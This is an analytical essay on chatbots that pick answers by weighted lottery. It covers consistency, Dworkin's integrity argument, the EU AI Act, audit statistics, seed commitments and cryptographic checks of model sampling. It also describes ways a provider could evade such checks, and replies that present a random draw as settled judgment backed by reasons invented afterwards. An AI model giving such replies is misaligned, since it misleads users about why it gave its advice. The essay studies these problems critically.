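Someone who wants a consistent chatbot may want it to give the same user the same answer each time they ask a question (repeatability), give different users the same answer to the same question (uniformity), or give answers to related questions that fit together (coherence). Or they may only want a stable rule, a fixed procedure that accounts for all the answers even when they differ.

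Two independent draws from the 50/10/40 lottery agree with probability 0.50² + 0.10² + 0.40² = 0.42, so they differ 58% of the time. This applies to one user who asks twice and to two users who ask once each. A chatbot that makes a new draw for every reply therefore fails on repeatability and uniformity. It may also fail on coherence if it draws separately for related questions. But it has a stable rule, since the probabilities are the same for every request and the developer can explain where they came from.

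Chatbots that don't use a lottery aren't fully consistent either. Their replies can vary even at temperature 0, and some models don't seem to follow one stable ranking. Chawla and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B's choices in moral dilemmas fitted a single ranking, while its choices between jokes looked like a mixture of about three rankings. They note that each user sees only one sampled response, so a model's preferences can look stable in aggregate while individual users get meaningfully different answers.

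For the same reason, users will rarely notice a lack of uniformity unless they compare answers with someone else. A lack of repeatability is much easier to notice. If every reply is a new draw, 81% of the people who ask the lending question three times will see at least two different answers, and they might reasonably conclude that the chatbot is guessing.

How much they would mind probably depends on the question. Someone deciding what to cook may welcome a new suggestion, but someone deciding about a loan needs advice they can act on. The loan is closer to the uses where Pásztor and colleagues consider randomness undesirable.

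### Dworkin's checkerboard laws

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument against settling disagreements by treating like cases differently. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagined a country evenly divided over abortion whose legislature bans it only for women born in even-numbered years. He called this a checkerboard law.

Westmoreland (1991), in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*, explains that Dworkin thought the law fair in one sense, because it reflects how opinion divides. Dworkin also thought we could not reject it on grounds of justice, since each side would expect fewer injustices under the compromise than under a complete victory for the other side. Yet most people would reject such a law. Dworkin's explanation was that it violates a separate ideal, which he called integrity. The state has to rely on a principle to justify its treatment of some women, then reject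 that principle to justify its treatment of the rest.

Dworkin thought people would object even if a computer produced the law from opinion polls, so that no legislator had to vote for the compromise. The lending chatbot does something close to this. Developers measure people's preferences, a program calculates the probabilities, and two users with the same problem get different answers.

Unlike a rule about birth years, a random draw gives everyone the same chance, but this justifies a lottery only if a chance is what people are owed. If a fair lottery decided who was permitted to have an abortion, a woman who lost would be unable to have one, while a woman in the same position who won could.

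Other philosophers agree that checkerboard laws are wrong but doubt that integrity is the reason. Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, argues that the abortion law is bad simply because there is no good reason to distinguish women by their date of birth. Laws often draw arbitrary lines, such as the exact birth date that makes someone old enough to vote in the next election, but there is a good reason to have some cutoff. By this standard, the developer has to explain why the answer should depend on a draw at all, when the chatbot could give everyone A, but doesn't have to explain why one user drew A and another drew C.

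Westmoreland raises the different problem that a checkerboard law can satisfy integrity. If a state's one principle is to minimize the total number of injustices, and a checkerboard law does that, then the law follows from a single principle. The lottery also satisfies integrity, because it follows from the single principle of choosing a policy that no other policy beats on average.

But this defense is not enough, because a single rule behind all the answers can still treat some people badly. Westmoreland notes that a state that minimized injustices might convict an innocent person to prevent several worse wrongs, and integrity would then permit it. The developer still needs a rule that is reasonable from the point of view of the person who gets the answer.

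### Do answers resemble rights?

Dworkin's positive argument for integrity concerns the use of force. Waldron (2019), in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, reconstructs it as a chain of necessary conditions. A state may coerce people only if they have an obligation to obey. Such an obligation requires a genuine community, whose members must treat the principles behind past decisions as a basis for new ones. Waldron finds gaps in the argument but thinks it contains important ideas.

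This chain doesn't apply when a chatbot gives advice. A user who gets answer A can ignore it and lend the money, and nobody will use force to stop them. The answers in the lending example also don't conflict the way permitting and forbidding abortion do. A developer can consistently believe that refusing is sensible, that there are considerations on both sides, and that more information would help.

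The objection has more force when answers rest on opposing principles. If a chatbot told one user that cities should cap rents because tenants come first, and told another that cities should not because owners' rights come first, the developer would have to accept each principle for one user and reject it for the other. The objection applies almost fully when an AI system makes decisions that people must accept, such as who receives a public benefit or whose post a forum removes. Two people with identical claims could get opposite decisions, with the state or the forum enforcing both.

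Dworkin modeled political integrity on the personal ideal of acting on settled convictions instead of whims, which we admire even in people we disagree with. Waldron thinks the reasons for valuing this in a person differ from the reasons for demanding it of a state. The personal ideal may be more relevant to a chatbot, since users go to it for advice as they might go to a friend. They would expect a friend to give the same advice on Thursday as on Monday unless something had changed, but they would be much less troubled if someone else's friend had advised something different.

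Disagreement does not necessarily excuse the developer from integrity, though. *The Circumstances of Integrity* (2009) describes the ideal of integrity as a response to problems that arise because a society lets more than one view of justice shape its policies. A developer who uses a lottery because people disagree is in a similar position.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The article does not require a system to give identical outputs for identical inputs.

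Suppose a system picks at random between two scoring models, one of which is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. If it picks each half the time, it will be right about 85% of the time each year. Its accuracy is then consistent in the article's sense, and its instructions for use would have to state that accuracy. The provider might still struggle to show that 85% is an appropriate level when the better model alone would achieve 90%.

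Another paragraph, which is harder to interpret, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur within the system or its environment. This most naturally refers to malfunctions and unexpected conditions, so it would not cover a deliberate draw with known probabilities. But the wording does not settle the question, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

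Technical standards may clarify it. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the standards will set out how providers can comply, and that officially published standards will create a presumption of conformity.

Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The article probably covers a bank's system for assessing a brother's creditworthiness, but probably not a chatbot that discusses a loan between brothers. Because it concerns how systems are designed and developed, it mainly affects providers, the companies that develop them. Deployers, the organizations that use the systems, have separate obligations.

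None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The rules will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

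### How many people one draw covers

Dworkin accepted that a divided society might have to compromise over which scheme of justice to adopt, but he opposed compromise inside the scheme, which had to be coherent. A developer can make a similar choice, because the von Neumann winner fixes each answer's probability on a given prompt but leaves open how the draws for different people or different days should be related.

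Courts treat a random draw differently depending on where in the process it happens. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, observes that a judge who decided a case by coin toss would commit serious misconduct, yet most courts assign cases to judges by lottery. If half the judges on a court would rule for the plaintiff and half for the defendant, random assignment gives each side the same chance as a coin toss. But the assigned judge must decide the case by reasons and apply them throughout.

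Suppose 900 people ask the chatbot about lending money to a brother, and their preferences follow the 45/30/25 pattern. Then 405 rank A first, 270 rank B first and 225 rank C first. The software could make a new draw for each answer, one draw per user, or one draw for everyone. Results would fall within the ranges in the table about 95% of the time.

| | New draw for each answer | One draw per user | One draw for everyone |
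|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's chances of A, B and C on first asking | 50 / 10 / 40 | 50 / 10 / 40 | 50 / 10 / 40 |
| Chance that one user's two answers differ | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance that two users' answers differ | 58% | 58% | 0% |
| Users who first get A | 420 to 480 | 420 to 480 | 900 or 0 |
| Users who first get their favorite | 293 to 346 | 293 to 346 | 405, 270 or 225 |
| Chance of getting C within three requests | 78% | 40% | 40% |

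Everyone's chances before the draw are the same in all three columns, so the majority margins give no reason to prefer one column to another. Drawing once per user restores repeatability, and drawing once for everyone restores both repeatability and uniformity.

Drawing anew for each answer also lets persistent users change the probabilities that the developer calculated. Suppose some people dislike A and ask up to three times, stopping once they get something else. They end up with A only 12.5% of the time, B 17.5% and C 70%. With one draw per user, asking again gives the same answer. A user who explicitly requests a different view should still get one, but that is a new request, which the chatbot can answer without pretending that its first answer has changed.

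### What a single draw for everyone gives up

Drawing one answer at random and giving it to everyone seems the most consistent choice, and it is the closest to the kind of compromise Dworkin accepted. But a single draw weakens the main argument for the lottery, which is that no other policy beats it.

Suppose the chatbot has made a separate draw for each of the 900 users, and a critic proposes giving everyone C instead. About 360 people already have C. Of the 450 who have A, about 247 would prefer C and 203 would not. Of the 90 who have B, about 22 would prefer C and 68 would not. Roughly 270 people would therefore gain and 270 would lose. Proposing A or B for everyone produces the same kind of tie. With many separate draws, the lottery's guarantee therefore holds approximately for the answers people received.

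If the developer draws one answer for everyone, the guarantee holds only before the draw. Whichever answer is drawn, a majority of the 900 people would prefer a particular alternative to it. By choosing A without a draw, the developer could have limited that majority to 495 people, the smallest possible.

A single draw for everyone therefore has little advantage over always giving A when each person uses the advice separately. It makes more sense for the club that must choose one venue, because every member has to accept the same outcome and a draw gives each venue's supporters a chance.

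One draw per user seems better suited to the lending question. Each person gets stable advice, and the guarantee still holds approximately across the population. Different users can still get different advice. Dworkin objected to this kind of difference in law, but it matters less for advice that people are free to ignore.

The developer can link the draws in other ways. If a couple use separate accounts, the software could make one draw for both, so they don't get different advice about the same brother. It could also assign A to exactly 450 of the 900 users, B to 90 and C to 360, in a random order. Each user would still have the same chance of getting each answer, but the totals would no longer vary.

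### Keeping answers stable over time

A draw per user works only if the software can recognize the user and the question. People open second accounts, ask without signing in and word the same question differently. The software would have to treat "Should I lend my brother money?" and "My brother wants another loan, what should I do?" as one question and reuse the earlier draw.

The developer must also decide what happens when people's preferences change. Suppose a new survey finds the 49/27/24 split from the earlier example, which makes the lottery 52/2/46. Redrawing for all 900 users would change the answers of about 499 of them, although the probabilities have changed only slightly. The software can instead keep the answers of everyone who has A or C and reassign 72 of the 90 users who have B, giving A to 18 of them and C to 54. If it picks these users at random, every user's overall chances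 match the new lottery, and only 8% of users get a different answer.

No method can avoid larger changes in users' answers when the lottery's probabilities change sharply. If a later survey put the first group just above half, A would get 100%, and the developer would have to change the answers of nearly half the users or keep giving some of them an answer the lottery no longer includes. Repeatability would then conflict with following current preferences. Deterministic policies face the same conflict, because they switch everyone's answer at once when a new response takes the lead.

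### Related questions

Linking draws across people does not prevent contradictions between questions. Suppose a user also asks whether to move money out of savings today for the brother's loan. People's preferences on this question form another cycle, and the lottery recommends moving all the money 40% of the time, half of it 30% of the time, and none of it 30% of the time. If the software draws separately for each question, then 50% × 70% = 35% of users, or 315 of the 900, will be told both to refuse the loan and to move money for it.

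The software can reduce this number by linking the two draws, so that every user advised to leave their savings alone is also advised to refuse. But A has a probability of 50% and moving money has a probability of 70%. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of users, or 180 people, must still get both. Removing the contradiction would require changing the probabilities for at least one question.

Such conflicts can also arise without randomness. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, show that any group of three or more people can reach a paradoxical result when a decision divides into smaller ones. On a court, the outcome may depend on whether the judges vote on each issue or on the case as a whole.

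A chatbot can have the same problem. Suppose a user asks whether they owe their brother help, whether a loan would be a good way to help him, and whether to lend him the money. Three equal groups of people answer as follows, and each group favors lending only if its first two answers are yes:

| Group | Owes him help? | Is a loan a good way to help? | Lend the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | yes | yes | yes |
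| One third | yes | no | no |
| One third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A chatbot that always gave the majority's answer would tell the user that they owe the brother help and that a loan is a good way to provide it, but that they should not lend the money. This policy is deterministic and uniform, but its three answers are jointly inconsistent. Each group agrees with two of these answers, but with only one of the three given by either other group. Training on one question at a time can therefore reward incoherent advice.

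### Drawing a whole position

To guarantee coherence, a developer would have to randomize over whole positions, where a position is a set of compatible answers to all the related questions. One position might be to refuse the loan and leave the savings alone. Another might be to ask about the brother's circumstances and move no money until the user replies. The software would draw one position for each user and take every later answer from it.

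To do this, developers have to ask people to compare whole positions, then calculate a new lottery from those comparisons, because preferences about single answers do not determine preferences about combinations. Ten questions with three acceptable answers each have 59,049 combinations, and even if most are incoherent, too many remain for people to compare. In practice, developers would have to write a few positions in advance, and their choice of which to include would influence the result.

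No other lottery over the same positions beats the new one, but another way of answering may beat it on a particular question. For example, the new lottery might give A, B and C a third of the time each on the lending question, and always giving A beats that mixture.

A simpler method is to draw an answer to the user's first question and then have the chatbot answer later questions consistently with it. This needs no list of positions, but the probabilities then depend on the order of the questions. If the user asks about the loan first, A has a probability of 50%. If the user asks about the savings first, the chatbot recommends moving money 70% of the time and can't then recommend refusing the loan, so A's probability is at most 30%.

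The method resembles Dworkin's account of how judges should treat earlier decisions. He compared judges to novelists who each write one chapter of the same book and try to make it read like the work of a single author. Waldron asks why law should be like a chain novel and not a collection of short stories. When a chatbot gives advice, one user's conversations about the brother should read like a single novel, because the user has to act on all of them together. But the conversations of 900 users can be like a collection of short stories, as long as each story makes sense by itself.

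## How a randomized policy can be audited

The 50/10/40 lottery allows all three answers, so a single reply about lending money to a brother can't show whether the chatbot followed it. An outside auditor has to check whether the answers come up in the stated proportions, which they can do by asking the question many times. They also have to check whether a particular user's answer came from an honest draw, which requires records that the developer must plan for in advance.

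### How many draws it takes to check the probabilities

Suppose the developer states that C has a probability of 40%, but the true figure is one third. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the error. The number of independent draws this takes is about

n = [(1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the stated probability and p₁ the true one. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here n is about 410. Halving the gap between the two probabilities makes n roughly four times as large.

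| Stated probability | True probability | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33.3% | about 410 |
| 40% | 20% | about 40 |
| 10% | 5% | about 240 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 2,600 |

Rare answers take more draws to check. If the developer halves the probability of an answer that should appear 40% of the time, an auditor needs about 40 draws to detect the change. For an answer that should appear 1% of the time, the auditor needs about 2,600 draws, and about 300 just to be 95% sure of seeing that answer at least once.

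The auditor can use fewer draws by checking the answer whose share would change most. If the developer had ignored the size of the margins and used equal thirds, B's share would rise from 10% to 33%, while C's would fall only from 40% to 33%. About 20 draws would usually be enough to detect the change in B.

An auditor who checks many prompts needs even more draws per prompt. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor who tests 100 honest lotteries should expect five false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across all 100 tests at 5% requires a stricter test, which raises the number of draws per prompt from 410 to about 990, or nearly 100,000 in total.

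An auditor has to repeat each wording of a prompt exactly, then compare the results across wordings. Pooling the prompts would take less work, but a pooled total can look right even when no single prompt gets a proper lottery. *Do Language Models Mix?* tested three models on a matching-pennies game and, in 35 of 36 comparisons, rejected the hypothesis that 12 versions of a prompt shared one underlying probability.

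The draws must also be independent. If the software draws once per user, 410 requests from one account contain only one draw, so the auditor needs 410 accounts or access to the developer's records.

Matching the stated probabilities is not enough if the developer calculated them from bad data. Anyone with the three margins can confirm in a minute that no answer beats the lottery, but the survey behind the margins is harder to check. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, points out that bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code, so randomization cannot rule it out. If a survey reached few people who prefer B, the lottery would give B too low a probability even if every draw followed the stated probabilities.

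### The visa lottery that did not randomize

The United States offers up to 50,000 diversity visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants, and selects applicants by lottery. For the 2012 program, the State Department received almost 15 million applications in 30 days. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Circuit, 2012), the department posted the results on May 1, 2011, and blocked access to them four days later after complaints that almost all the winners had applied on the first two days.

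The complaints were right, because a new computer program that was supposed to shuffle the applications within each region had left them almost exactly in order of arrival. Ninety-eight percent of the winners had applied on the first two days. In a random draw, the figure would have been about 7% if applications had come in evenly. The State Department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) voided the results because they did not represent the fair, random selection required by law.

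The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that the contractor had tested whether the computer program selected the right number of people and applied the right limit to each region. Those tests could not reveal the fault, because a program that takes the first applicants in line also selects the right number. Comparing the winners' application dates with everyone else's would have revealed it. The State Department's technology office for consular systems, which was responsible for the program, had also dropped a commercial statistics package that had worked for years, without involving its own independent testing team in the change.

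Outsiders could see this error in the totals because it was large and affected every region. A few dishonest draws would not have shown up there.

### How an operator can hide behind chance

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains why randomness can make a decision hard to challenge. If a rule allows an outcome with nonzero probability, the outcome alone can't prove that someone broke the rule. An operator can also rerun the program, thousands of times in a few minutes if necessary, until it produces the desired result.

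Suppose the secretary of the 100-member club wants to hold the dinner at venue B, which has a 10% chance of winning the lottery. The secretary could rerun the lottery until B wins, which would take ten runs on average. Members would see only that B had won, as it should one year in ten. Even three wins in a row would happen by chance one time in a thousand, and members would have to wait three years to see them.

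A large number of answers doesn't help reveal interference if the operator interferes in only a few cases. If a developer made sure that ten particular users out of 900 got A, the expected number of A answers would rise from 450 to 455, well within the range of 420 to 480 that a lottery without interference usually produces.

Publishing the program would not solve this. Kroll and colleagues note that the visa program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who ran it again would get different winners. Someone who reads the code can learn what the program would do but can't confirm that it produced a given result.

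### Commitments, seeds and logs

The remedy is to make every draw reproducible. Software can calculate as many random-looking numbers as it needs from one starting number, called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The developer then has to show that it didn't choose the seed to favor anyone. For the lending chatbot, the procedure could work as follows:

1. The developer picks a long secret seed, R, and publishes a commitment to it. A commitment is a short code calculated from R that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out R from the code, and the developer can't later find a different seed that fits it. The developer also commits to the software, including the probabilities.
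2. After that, a public source produces a second number, K, for example from dice rolled at a public ceremony.
3. When a user asks about the loan, the software combines R, K and the user's identifier into a number between 0 and 1, which selects A, B or C by the same cutoffs as before (0.50 and 0.60).
4. The software logs the request, the identifier, the number and the answer, and gives the user a receipt.
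5. At the end of the month, the developer reveals R and switches to a new seed. Anyone with a receipt can check R against the commitment, repeat the calculation and compare the answers.

In a toy version, R is 37, K is 58, and the software adds both to the user's number and keeps the last two digits of the sum as a decimal. User 16 gets 37 + 58 + 16 = 111, which becomes 0.11, so the answer is A. User 75 gets 170, which becomes 0.70, so the answer is C. A real system would replace the addition with a cryptographic function, because one known result would otherwise reveal R.

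Both numbers are necessary. If the software used only R, the developer could try seeds in private until a chosen user drew the desired answer. If it used only K, users could calculate their draws in advance and open accounts until one account drew C. The developer must also commit to R before seeing K, or they could choose R to suit it. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) applies the same method to airport screening. The screening agency commits to R before the dice determine K, so a traveler picked for a search can later confirm that the selection was random.

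People have to trust the source of K. Kroll and colleagues mention that someone could rig the source, and that the 1969 US draft lottery was biased by month of birth even though nobody had tampered with it. They suggest mixing numbers from several sources, such as a public agency, an independent organization and the users themselves. The mixture is unpredictable as long as one source is honest and the others can't adjust their numbers after seeing the honest source's number.

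A dishonest employee who knows R could still calculate a friend's draw in advance and suggest an account name that will get C. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in systems whose secret key stays fixed. Its solution uses fresh public data from the latest block of a blockchain for every request. The verifier accepts the first valid result after a set time, so nobody can rerun the procedure and keep the best result. The design also gets its randomness from a quantum computer, which seems unnecessary for loan advice. A chatbot could use the blockchain data alone, but the user would have to wait for the next block.

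Rerunning the software with the same seed gives the same number, but the developer still decides which lottery applies. For example, "My brother wants another loan" could count as the lending question, which keeps the user's earlier draw, or as a new question, which gets a new draw. The log should therefore include the user's words and the rule that matched them to a question, so that an auditor can check whether the developer made exceptions when it was convenient.

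Such a log contains private information, including who asked about a brother's debts, so the developer can publish commitments to the entries instead of the entries themselves. A zero-knowledge proof can then show, without revealing the private data, that the committed software and inputs produced the committed answer. Kroll and colleagues propose this for the visa lottery, but add that it is harder to prove that the operator has not inserted fake applicants, which matters whenever a lottery distributes something scarce.

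### Checking that the stated model wrote the answer

If software outside the model makes the draw, a reader can usually tell whether the model wrote the answer it was told to write. Auditing is harder when developers have trained the model itself to randomize, because the draw then happens as the model samples tokens. The auditor therefore has to confirm that the provider ran the stated model with the stated seed and settings.

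Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check a provider's sampling by repeating it. Many systems sample by adding a random number, calculated from a seed, to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. A verifier who has the model and the seed can recompute these totals and measure how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest one. Rounding differences still cause some disagreement, but over 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest.

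Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models. Their method detected a cheaper 4-bit version of the model within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). For two of the models, it detected a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens. For the third, it did not reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from different kinds of hardware. That change would hardly affect a lottery, because if one word decides the answer, probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40% become about 49%, 11% and 40%.

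A single replaced word is more worrying because the method averages over hundreds of tokens, while the choice between A and C may depend on one. An auditor should examine that token separately. Without tampering, a mismatch there should occur only when two tokens are almost tied.

Developers have their own reasons to run such checks. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. In the lending example, a bug like that could remove A from the lottery.

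Cryptographic proofs can give much stronger guarantees. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a given model produced every token of a reply, including the random choices. The seed for those choices depends on a number supplied by the user, the prompt, the settings and a commitment to the model's weights. The chance that a false claim passes is about 1 in 2¹⁰³. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text and costs about 6 cents for a 4,096-token request.

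The method works only for models with public weights, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights anyway. The provider must also serve a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and for one model this version's top choice matched the original's at only 86% of positions. A provider could refuse requests until a user's number led to a seed it liked, so auditors should also count refusals. Solberg notes that FlashProve, a similar system from Anthropic, does not check sampling.

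For models with secret weights, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that check a random selection of the computation. A response that breaks the limits has at most a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of passing, but by default the limits allow just under half of the tokens to violate the sampling rule. Lowering that share to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073, and the provider could still replace the one word that decides the lottery. The provider can also redraw its own random number, which Song explicitly excludes from the guarantee. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has a similar weakness, since in its setup for a 70-billion-parameter model, a spot check has a 3 in 161 chance (about 2%) of catching one particular faulty piece of the computation.

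Users who receive only text can check even less. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. For each of 26 honest services, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a provider secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with another model, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, but never in one of the other three. The test can reveal that a provider has swapped models, but not whether a lottery was honest, because A, B and C are all answers that the advertised model would write.

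Logging random draws made outside the model currently gives better evidence about a single answer than most methods for checking the model's own sampling, and it takes far less computation than a full proof.

### What a developer owes someone who drew a less favorable answer

Suppose a user wanted A and the software drew 0.55, so the user got B. The developer can explain exactly how this happened by showing the seed, the public number and the calculation. Kroll and colleagues call such a decision fully explainable. But the explanation doesn't show why B suits this user better than A, because the lottery's result didn't depend on that.

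People who lose under a fixed rule can often act on the explanation. An applicant whose credit score falls below a lender's cutoff can correct a data error or try to raise the score. Someone who loses a draw has nothing to improve and can object only to the lottery itself. The developer should therefore explain which answers were in the lottery, why each was acceptable, where the probabilities came from, and how to check the draw. When the answers are advice, the developer should also offer to show the others, which takes almost no effort and may be all the user wants.

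Winners can also need this evidence. Kroll and colleagues report that some people suspect the US government of choosing visa lottery winners for political reasons, and that winners may face reprisals at home as supposed collaborators. A draw that anyone can verify would help protect them.

The loser of an honest draw isn't entitled to another one, since redrawing on request would let persistent users change the probabilities. A faulty draw should be redone, though the visa case shows that this can be painful. About 22,000 people had already seen that they had won, and some sued to keep their places. The D.C. Circuit ruled that they had no right to enforce an unlawful lottery, and that restoring their places would be at least as unfair to the winners of the second one. A chatbot's developer can redraw the answers, but it can't take back advice that someone has already followed, so it should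 also tell the people affected.

These checks require records, and a commitment does not stop a developer from deleting the seed or refusing to reveal it. Kroll and colleagues suggest following US federal courts, which may presume that lost electronic information was unfavorable to a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it and intended to keep it from the other side. An auditor could likewise presume that a draw was dishonest if the developer deliberately destroyed the records. Developers should keep the records for at least as long as users can challenge a draw, and longer if the software reuses a user's earlier draw for later questions.

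### Whether fixed answers are easier to audit

The computer scientist Edward Felten, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms*, calls accountability trivial when an algorithm is deterministic, public and has known inputs, because anyone can run it and compare the results. A chatbot that is supposed to answer A every time is easy to audit for the same reason, since one reply of C shows that something went wrong. If the chatbot uses the lottery instead, that reply doesn't prove an error, and even a large error can take dozens of draws to find.

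Language models only partly fit Felten's description. Many have secret weights, and their replies can vary even at temperature 0. The larger problem is that rerunning a model shows what it does but not why. Kroll and colleagues make this point about machine learning in general. The designers don't write the decision rule, so there is no written rule to check the behavior against.

When preferences form a cycle, there may be no good reason to always give the same answer. An auditor could ask the RLHF model from the three-color experiment a thousand times, get "green" every time, and still not learn why everyone should get green. The consistency would make an accident of training look deliberate. A documented lottery would be easier to justify, because the auditor could trace each probability to the margin by which people preferred one color to another.

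But developers can document a fixed answer too. They could publish the margins, state that they use the Minimax rule, and show that A has the narrowest defeat. An auditor could check the calculation by hand and then test the chatbot with a few questions. With no seeds to protect or draws to log, a documented fixed rule is easier to audit than any lottery, though a documented lottery is still easier to audit than an unexplained fixed answer.

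## What honesty requires when an answer was drawn at random

An auditor with the logs can see that software drew a piece of advice at random, but the user sees only the advice, probably with some reasons for it. Whether the reply deceives the user depends on what it claims or implies, which varies a great deal by question.

### Four possible faults in three replies

A reply drawn at random could be dishonest in four ways. It could assert something false, present the drawn answer as the system's settled judgment, offer reasons invented after the draw as though they had led to the answer, or conceal that other users get a different answer.

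Suppose a chatbot uses the 50/10/40 lottery for three questions, and each time it draws the answer that has a 50% probability. It tells one user "my favorite color is red", another "the best reading of this poem is X", and a third "you should take the job". Half the people who ask each question get a different answer.

| Possible fault | Favorite color | Poem | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assertion | Only if taken literally | Asserted without grounds | Depends on what "should" implies |
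| Draw presented as a judgment | Trivial | Yes | Yes |
| Invented reasons | Only if the chatbot explains its taste | Likely, since readings need arguments | Likely, and the user may act on them |
| Other answers concealed | Harmless | Could mislead a student | Could change the decision |

A draw doesn't give the chatbot a favorite color, so the first reply is literally false. But in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) doesn't count made-up statistics as lying when a user requests them for a satirical article, because that user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Someone making small talk about colors probably has no such expectation either. A psychologist studying whether language models have stable preferences would expect the truth, so the same reply would mislead them.

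The reply about the poem is harder to excuse because "best" compares X with the other readings. The developer allowed three readings because each was acceptable, then drew one at random because people's preferences didn't single any of them out. X may be the best reading, but that procedure didn't establish it. "One good reading of this poem is X" would avoid the problem and is hardly any longer.

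### The argument that a drawn recommendation misleads

The reply about the job contains no word like "best", so the case against it needs an argument:

1. Someone who recommends an option implies that their reasons favor it over the alternatives.
2. A draw among acceptable options supplies no such reasons.
3. A drawn recommendation therefore implies something false.

The false implication can do harm even if every sentence in the reply is true. Suppose the user thinks the job is equally likely to be right or wrong for her, and believes the chatbot gives the right advice 80% of the time. When it recommends the job, she should become 80% confident that the job is right for her. But if software picked the advice at random, she was just as likely to hear it whether the job was right or wrong for her, so her confidence should have stayed at 50%.

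One could dispute the first premise for recommendations about small matters, which often mean only that an option is good enough. A friend who names a Thai restaurant when asked where to eat implies that the food is good, not that every other restaurant is worse. But people who ask whether to change jobs usually want to know which choice is better, and "you should" sounds like an answer to that question.

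The second premise is particularly strong in a cycle, where every answer loses to another. If preferences about the job follow the same pattern as in the lending example, 55% of people prefer one particular alternative over "you should take the job". The developer's survey therefore contains some evidence against the answer the user got.

A draw can give people a reason to act when they have agreed to be bound by it. If the 100-member club draws venue B, its members have a reason to hold the dinner there. The job applicant has made no such agreement, and the number drawn is unrelated to her career, so the draw gives her no reason to follow the answer it selected.

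However, the second premise also counts against some policies that never randomize. Suppose the chatbot tells everyone to take the job because that answer loses by the smallest margin among annotators. It hasn't weighed this user's salary, family or prospects. The false implication comes mostly from presenting other people's preferences as a judgment about her case, and a fixed answer does that too. The lottery adds a further problem because it can give two people in the same position different advice, and nothing about either of them explains the difference.

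### Is a choice among acceptable answers an assertion?

One reply to the argument is that picking an acceptable option doesn't assert anything. An agent that books one of two equally good flights would deceive the traveler only if it claimed that the other flight was worse.

We can test how far this reply extends by adding "though the alternatives are just as good" to an answer and checking whether it still makes sense. "Try the Thai restaurant" still makes sense with the addition, but "The best reading is X" becomes a contradiction. "You should take the job, though turning it down is just as good" is at least very odd, which suggests that the original sentence implied a comparison. "Taking the job would be reasonable" passes the test, but it is much less like the advice the user asked for.

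### People also choose at random

Another reply is that people also leave close decisions to chance, and some evidently want to. *Do Language Models Mix?* cites a 2017 experiment in which 29% of subjects paid a small fee at least once to have a simulated coin choose between two gambles for them.

But those subjects knew about the coin and were choosing for themselves. A friend who secretly tossed a coin and then told you to take the job would also have misled you, so the human comparison is a better reason to allow random choice than to allow hiding it.

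Some advisers don't know how arbitrary their advice is. A career counselor might recommend a job on Monday and advise against it on Thursday because of a change of mood. If the counselor doesn't notice the mood's effect, the advice is unreliable but sincere. A developer who programs a model to choose its answer by lottery knows exactly how likely each answer is, so the developer can't claim ignorance as an excuse. Developers of ordinary chatbots are somewhere in between, since they know that sampling can change the advice but may not have measured how often it does.

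### Reasons written after the draw

In the simplest reliable design, software draws the answer at random and a language model then writes it up. If the answer is "take the job", the model will probably mention the higher salary and better prospects. Those can be good reasons to take the job, but the reply is false if it presents them as the cause of the recommendation, for instance by saying "I recommend this because of the salary".

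Debaters argue for sides assigned by coin flip, and nobody accuses them of lying, because the audience knows the rules. OpenAI likewise lets its models argue for almost any position on request, and the user who made the request knows why the model is arguing for it. But someone who asked for advice doesn't know why the model argued for the answer it gave.

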